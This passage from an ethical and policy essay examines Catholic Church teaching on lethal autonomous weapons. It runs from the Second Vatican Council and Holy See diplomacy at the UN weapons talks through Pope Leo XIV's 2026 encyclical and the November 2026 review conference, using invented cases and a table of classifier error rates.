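The examples prove less than they seem to, though. A laser-guided bomb goes where a person points the laser, and the homing missiles in the paper home in on the target that "the human operator intends to hit". A treaty that let machines steer weapons but required people to choose the targets would keep these benefits. A few of the weapons, such as submunitions that search for tanks, do find their own targets, but none of the examples shows a machine distinguishing a fighter from a civilian.

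Machines may learn to do that. The Washington think tank CNAS said in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that arguments for a ban "make little sense" if they rest on the technology of the day, because technology changes. The Church should take this argument seriously because it expects its teaching to last.

In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales grant that autonomous weapons may be more precise, cause fewer civilian casualties, and reduce the role of fear and vengeance in battle. But they say these benefits do not override the "paramount importance" of human supervision. They rely on Tomasi's argument about mercy, quoting his 2014 remark that such human qualities are "neither replaceable nor programmable". They too support a moratorium until states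 have agreed a treaty.

This answer is candid, but the bishops do not discuss one of its consequences. If machines become better than people at avoiding harm to civilians, human supervision will sometimes lead to civilian deaths that a machine acting alone would have avoided.

The reason for accepting that drawback has to be that precision does not make a weapon morally responsible. According to Fox News, Balestrero told the GGE in August 2024 that autonomous weapons "cannot be considered as morally responsible entities".

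The United States agrees that machines bear no responsibility. In 2024 it insisted that the law binds states and people, that the person using the weapon must comply with the law, and that automatic logs could make it easier to hold someone to account. The disagreement is over whether an officer who launches the weapon has decided on a death if she does not know whom the machine will select. The United States answers that she needs to exercise judgement over the use of force. It distinguishes judgement from control, because an operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends has control but uses almost no judgement. The Holy See presumably says "meaningful" control to exclude that operator, but then it has to explain what she should do instead.

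Paragraph 80 is therefore marginal to the argument. If the wrong is that no person decided on a particular death, it occurs even when a machine accurately kills one enemy soldier, and the Council's words about cities add nothing. Those words apply in full if the wrong is mass slaughter, but they apply equally to human pilots. The only part of paragraph 80 that can still support the argument from moral agency is the plea about responsibility that Leo quoted.

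### Three invented cases

**A swarm in a city.** A commander sends thousands of small armed drones into a large city district with orders to kill everyone there. This falls under paragraph 80, at least if the district is big enough to count as an extensive area. The buildings may survive, but it would be perverse to excuse the commander for that. Precision is no defence either. Every drone may hit exactly the person it aims at, and the attack is still indiscriminate because it spares nobody. (If the drones killed only members of one ethnic group, they would discriminate very well, and the crime would be the extermination that the Council condemns in paragraph 79.)

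Autonomy makes this crime easier, but infantry with rifles could commit it too. The argument from moral agency adds little, since the commander plainly intended every death. Defenders of autonomous weapons also condemn the crime. Draft articles that the United States and six other countries submitted to the GGE would forbid autonomous weapons designed to target civilians.

**A missile at sea.** A warship fires a missile that searches an area of open sea for a military radar signal and dives at the first source it finds. Paragraph 80 does not apply, because there is no city and, if only warships are in the area, there are no civilians. Only the argument from moral agency could condemn the launch, and it is doubtful that it does. Sailors will die and no person picked their ship, but an officer had decided to attack the warships in that area, and what the machine selected was a radar.

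The International Committee of the Red Cross, in an extract published by the Arms Control Association, thinks the loss of human agency and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons against people, while limits on those that attack objects would depend on the risk to human life. Word on Fire's *No Machine Should Choose* (2024), a Catholic essay that supports the Holy See, also considers a partial ban that depends on context. A treaty banning this missile would have to rest on the strictest form of the argument from moral agency.

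A hypothetical autonomous weapon flies over a town of 10,000 civilians and 100 combatants and attacks anyone it classifies as a combatant. It misclassifies 1 per cent of each group, so its maker could truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. It attacks 99 combatants and 100 civilians. About half the people it attacks are civilians because civilians outnumber combatants in the town by 100 to 1.

| Civilians | Combatants | Error rate | Civilians flagged | Combatants flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
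|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Paragraph 80 does not cover even the first row. The weapon does not attack 9,900 of the civilians, so the attack does not tend toward the destruction of the town with its people, even on the looser reading of the Latin. But a commander who knows these figures and launches anyway violates distinction, and just war doctrine condemns that independently of the Council's sentence on cities. The American draft articles support the same conclusion, since they make lawful reliance on a machine depend partly on its likely performance and on the available alternatives.

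This objection weakens as the error rate falls. With a perfect classifier, the weapon would kill 100 combatants and no civilians, but no person would have chosen any of those killed. Anyone who still objected would be relying only on the argument from moral agency.

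## 2026: Pope Leo's encyclical and the Geneva conference

In February 2026 the Holy See made its argument from moral agency at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva that is separate from the CCW and includes all the nuclear powers. Its representative, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, said that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, human moral judgement disappears along with "the burden of responsibility", which makes conflict more likely. Crux (2026) reported that he asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using them.

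In 2015, the Geneva mission accepted that whoever activates a machine bears the final responsibility. Pacho made the bolder claim that nobody bears it any longer, though he may have meant that people stop feeling responsible, which is more plausible.

Pacho had a difficult audience. He complained that years of stalemate had kept the Conference from negotiating disarmament treaties, which is its purpose. In January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the armed forces to build AI and autonomy more fully into their planning, tactics and experiments. Crux reported that companies reluctant to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons were already facing threats of a backlash.

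Pacho went further than the Council on nuclear weapons. The bishops of 1965 did not settle the facts about deterrence, but he said it rests on an irrational belief in threats of force rather than in justice, law and trust (Vatican News, *Holy See*). In July the Vatican promoted a Rome Declaration on limiting military AI and keeping it from controlling nuclear weapons (InfoVaticana, *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional*, 2026). In the autumn a Vatican diplomat called the renewed prominence of nuclear weapons in military doctrine "particularly troubling", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*.

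### The encyclical on weapons

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, carries far more authority than a diplomat's speech. Leo signed it on 15 May, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. Its last chapter is largely about war, and paragraphs 197 to 200 deal with AI weapons.

Leo first repeats the argument of *Antiqua et nova* about last resort. He then answers people who speak of "artificial moral agents" and expect machines to tell right from wrong more consistently than humans do. He writes that moral judgement takes conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and that calculation cannot replace these. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems."

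Better sensors would not resolve this objection. The words "or otherwise irreversible" also extend the rule beyond killing, so a machine should not decide to wreck a city's water supply, even if the attack kills nobody that day.

Leo sets out three criteria in paragraph 199. First, people must be able to identify and verify the chain of responsibility, which includes those who design, train, authorise and use the technology. Second, speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war. Third, those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effects on defenceless people. Under the third criterion he adds that technology lowers the moral threshold if it lets people attack without seeing a human face, which also applies to bombers and artillery.

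The criterion about time is the most useful of the three because it partly answers the American objection about the operator who approves every strike by reflex. Leo holds that the operator needs enough time to judge, so an army that gives her forty targets a minute has taken the decision away from her even though she still presses the button. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in seconds does not necessarily break the rule, since destroying a missile does not normally kill anyone. Leo doesn't say how much time is enough, or what a commander should do if the enemy doesn't allow that much.

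Paragraph 200 turns the criteria into three "non-negotiable requirements". Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system's decisions came about, so that blame does not fall on "the machine". The decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". States and others must agree on a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

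The first requirement could be stricter than it looks. A log can show who launched a weapon and when, but if the weapon runs on a neural network, the log may not show why the software picked one man and not another. If investigators must be able to reconstruct that step too, many systems now in development would fail the requirement. But Leo does not use the word "moratorium" in these four paragraphs or ask for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though his diplomats had been doing both for years.

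### Twelve notes, none on total war

Leo cites *Gaudium et spes* in twelve of the encyclical's 224 notes. The notes refer to paragraphs 11, 22, 24 to 27, 36 and 44, which concern matters such as human dignity and the common good. None refers to paragraphs 79 to 82. In the chapter on war, he cites the constitution once, for paragraph 26's teaching on the growing interdependence of peoples. In the paragraphs on AI weapons, he cites only paragraphs 99 and 103 of *Antiqua et nova*.

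The encyclical's passage on weapons leads to the Council's condemnation only indirectly. Its notes cite *Antiqua et nova*, where paragraph 99 has a footnote to the Council's paragraphs 80 and 81. Leo also quotes Paul VI's plea to the United Nations in October 1965, "Never again war", from a speech that the Council cites in its own note on total war. Leo had quoted paragraph 80 himself five months before he signed the encyclical, and he gives no reason for leaving it out.

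The encyclical repeats some of the Council's thinking without citing it. Leo writes that military spending hurts the poorest through cuts to health care, education and social services, a complaint close to the bishops' in paragraph 81. He also calls it an error to think nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security, and warns that "miniaturized" nuclear weapons make their use seem more viable. In 1964 Hannan had defended nuclear weapons by arguing that scientists could now control their effects. Leo considers that kind of improvement dangerous, and he objects to autonomous weapons that make war easier for the same reason.

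Paragraph 209 resembles the Council's words on criminal orders, though again Leo does not cite them. He tells scientists, business owners and investors that people who look only at their own sector may think their work is morally neutral and end up cooperating, perhaps unknowingly, in new forms of violence. By then, companies under pressure from the Pentagon had to decide whether to refuse to cooperate.

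### Is just war theory "outdated"?

The most disputed sentence in the encyclical comes before the passage on AI weapons. In paragraph 192 Leo calls just war theory "outdated" and complains that people have too often used it to defend any kind of war. He makes an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". When Cardinal Michael Czerny presented the encyclical in Sofia in the week of the Geneva conference, he said that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

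The case against autonomous weapons relies on distinction and proportionality, two rules from the tradition that Leo calls outdated. A government could therefore ask why it should take these rules from a Church that has given up the theory behind them.

One reply is that the two rules are also part of humanitarian law, which binds states whatever theologians decide. A diplomat needs only the law to show that a weapon is unlawful, but the Holy See also claims that only a person can apply these rules, and the law does not explain why. In 2015 its Geneva mission justified this claim through prudence and the principle of double effect, which come from the same Catholic tradition of moral reasoning as just war doctrine.

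A better reply is that Leo still uses the just war tests himself. Five paragraphs after the disputed sentence he appeals to last resort, and in paragraph 199 he insists on distinguishing combatants from civilians. In paragraph 203 he laments that people now regard proportionality in responding to aggression as a naïve relic. His note to the disputed sentence quotes a passage from *Fratelli tutti* in which Francis objects to "preventive" attacks and to wars that cause graver evils than they remove. Those objections are also just war tests, and Leo could hardly criticize governments for failing these tests if he had rejected them.

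So Leo probably means that the theory can no longer be used to permit going to war, while its limits on fighting still apply. This fits the rest of the chapter better than Czerny's reported reading does, but it doesn't fully explain why Leo wrote that the theory is outdated and not merely that governments abuse it. He also says he is "reaffirming" the point, although the passage he quotes from Francis criticises an overly broad reading of the right of defence, not the right itself. That right needs its own tests, because whoever decides whether a country has defended itself in the strictest sense will have to ask about last resort and proportion again.

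The Council's condemnation of destroying cities holds on either reading, since the bishops applied it even to a purely defensive war. The argument from moral agency also holds, because it concerns who decides to kill, not whether the war is just. But limiting war to self-defence does little to restrict autonomous weapons, because a small country attacked by a larger one may have the strongest reason to want machines in place of the soldiers it lacks. Leo answers that states can quickly use for attack what they built for defence.

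### A Catholic case for military AI

Catholics who want armies to use AI responsibly rather than renounce it can find support in the same chapter. Leo grants in paragraph 183 that AI can improve the defence and protection of civilians. In paragraph 198, just after ruling out letting machines decide to kill, he says it is still important to instil values and sound judgement in AI systems as far as possible, and to allow AI models to "establish appropriate boundaries".

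The last phrase relates to the Council's praise for people who resist criminal orders. A machine cannot disobey out of conscience, but engineers could build one that will not fire on a crowd, which would save some lives. However, the government that gives the orders may also control the software, and could then remove this restriction whenever it wanted.

The American position goes further. Craig Hesketh, in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, quotes a March 2026 briefing paper in which the US Department of Defense wrote that human judgement over lethal force "does not require manual human control of the weapon system" but does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon.

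Leo's text doesn't plainly exclude this. An officer who sends a weapon against an armoured column has decided to use lethal force, and she can answer for it. But his reference to recognising the other as a person counts against the American view, because she cannot recognise someone she does not know is there. If Leo meant that strictly, he would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire. The mission's argument about intention already had this problem in 2015. The case for responsible military AI is strongest where software warns people about civilians or calls off an attack, and much weaker where it chooses whom to kill, which the encyclical rejects.

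### Towards the review conference

The GGE's last two sessions before the Seventh Review Conference were scheduled for March and 31 August to 4 September, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Before the second session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told states that the GGE's draft report was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. The GGE adopted its final report on 3 September.

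In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans on their own. Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that they called the November conference the clearest available path to negotiations.

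On 30 October, Leo himself said that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and asked the states due to meet in Geneva for concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026). Paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical contain no such explicit call for a ban.

He added that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled." This again resembles Pius XII's 1954 test, though Leo did not mention him in the published passages. The appeal also has human "oversight" where the encyclical has "control". An officer can oversee a machine that picks its own targets, so a treaty drafter would have to choose between the two words.

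### The working paper

The conference met from 16 to 20 November. The Holy See submitted a working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, which Payne (2026) dates to 19 November in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*. Much of it comes from the encyclical, including the point that machines calculate while moral judgement takes conscience, and the phrase about effective, self-aware and responsible control. The Holy See also argued in the paper that peace and reconstruction after a war depend on how the two sides fought it, and warned of "even more inhumane conduct", the phrase in the headline of Spirit FM's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*.

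The Holy See's delegation in Geneva again said that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that no machine can replace. InfoVaticana noted that the delegation stayed out of the dispute over just war and argued from humanitarian law. This was prudent, since Cardinal Czerny was speaking in Sofia that same week. The delegation also revived the 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation.

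Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See's central request is a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons and "a clear and specific prohibition" on those that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties." A binding agreement would regulate the rest.

This is narrower and more precise than the general prohibition that Tomasi and Jurkovič had sought. It would ban a swarm sent to kill everyone in a city district. It would also ban a weapon that hunts combatants in a town, even with a perfect classifier, because that weapon targets people. A missile that homes in on a warship's radar is harder to categorize. Its target is an object, and the sailors' deaths are not accidental, so on a literal reading neither prohibition covers it unless attacking a crewed ship counts as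 targeting its crew.

The second prohibition is stricter than the rule of proportionality, which tolerates some accidental deaths. Under the Holy See's wording, a commander could lawfully order a strike from a gun crew but not from an autonomous weapon, even if both would cause the same small number of accidental deaths. Since the victims are no better off with the gun crew, the diplomats can defend that difference only by appealing to moral agency.

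The diplomats also warned, Catholic Culture reported, that the two sides' algorithms might interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, if both sides program their drones to return fire at once, one drone might mistake a flare for an attack and start shooting. The other side's drones would shoot back, and both fleets may be fighting before any officer has understood the first error. This danger would remain even if each system worked as its designers intended. Such an escalation resembles the "inexorable chain of events" in paragraph 80, although the Council was describing events that push people into terrible decisions, and here the machines would act before people had decided anything.

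That parallel is an inference. According to news reports, the paper is based on the encyclical and earlier papal and Vatican statements. The reports do not mention the Council, though reporters could easily have missed a reference in a footnote.

### An accord by 2028, perhaps

Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) appeared on the opening day. Seven states proposed negotiations. Early on 21 November, some hours after the conference was due to close, the parties reached consensus on a weaker plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

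Since the CCW works by consensus, a treaty there needs the agreement of states that oppose a ban. ICN pointed out that the United States was one of them. The result gives those states a good deal of room, because a "possible accord" could be a treaty or only a code of conduct.

This was a poor result for the Holy See, which had asked for a binding instrument and in 2025 had backed 2026 as the date for a treaty. Without binding rules, states may go on developing and fielding these weapons until 2028, during the period the Holy See wanted a moratorium to cover. In 2016 Jurkovič could still urge a ban before armies had the weapons. By 2026 the company Scout AI had publicly demonstrated a strike mission that AI agents carried out from start to finish, so two more years of talks are a harmful delay.

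Catholic writers continued the argument around the time of the conference. On 18 November, midway through the meeting, Nass (2026) restated the case for a ban in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, arguing that a machine has neither conscience nor any understanding of human dignity. On 30 November, Balthasar (2026) argued in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight must cover a weapon's entire lifecycle and not only the moment of attack. Leo could agree, since he held designers and trainers answerable as well as users. The American officials could agree too, since they also look for human judgement well before the weapon fires. But they think those earlier decisions can replace a human choice of target, and the Holy See does not. If the accord of 2028 merely requires "human control", both sides could sign it without settling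 whether a human must choose the target.
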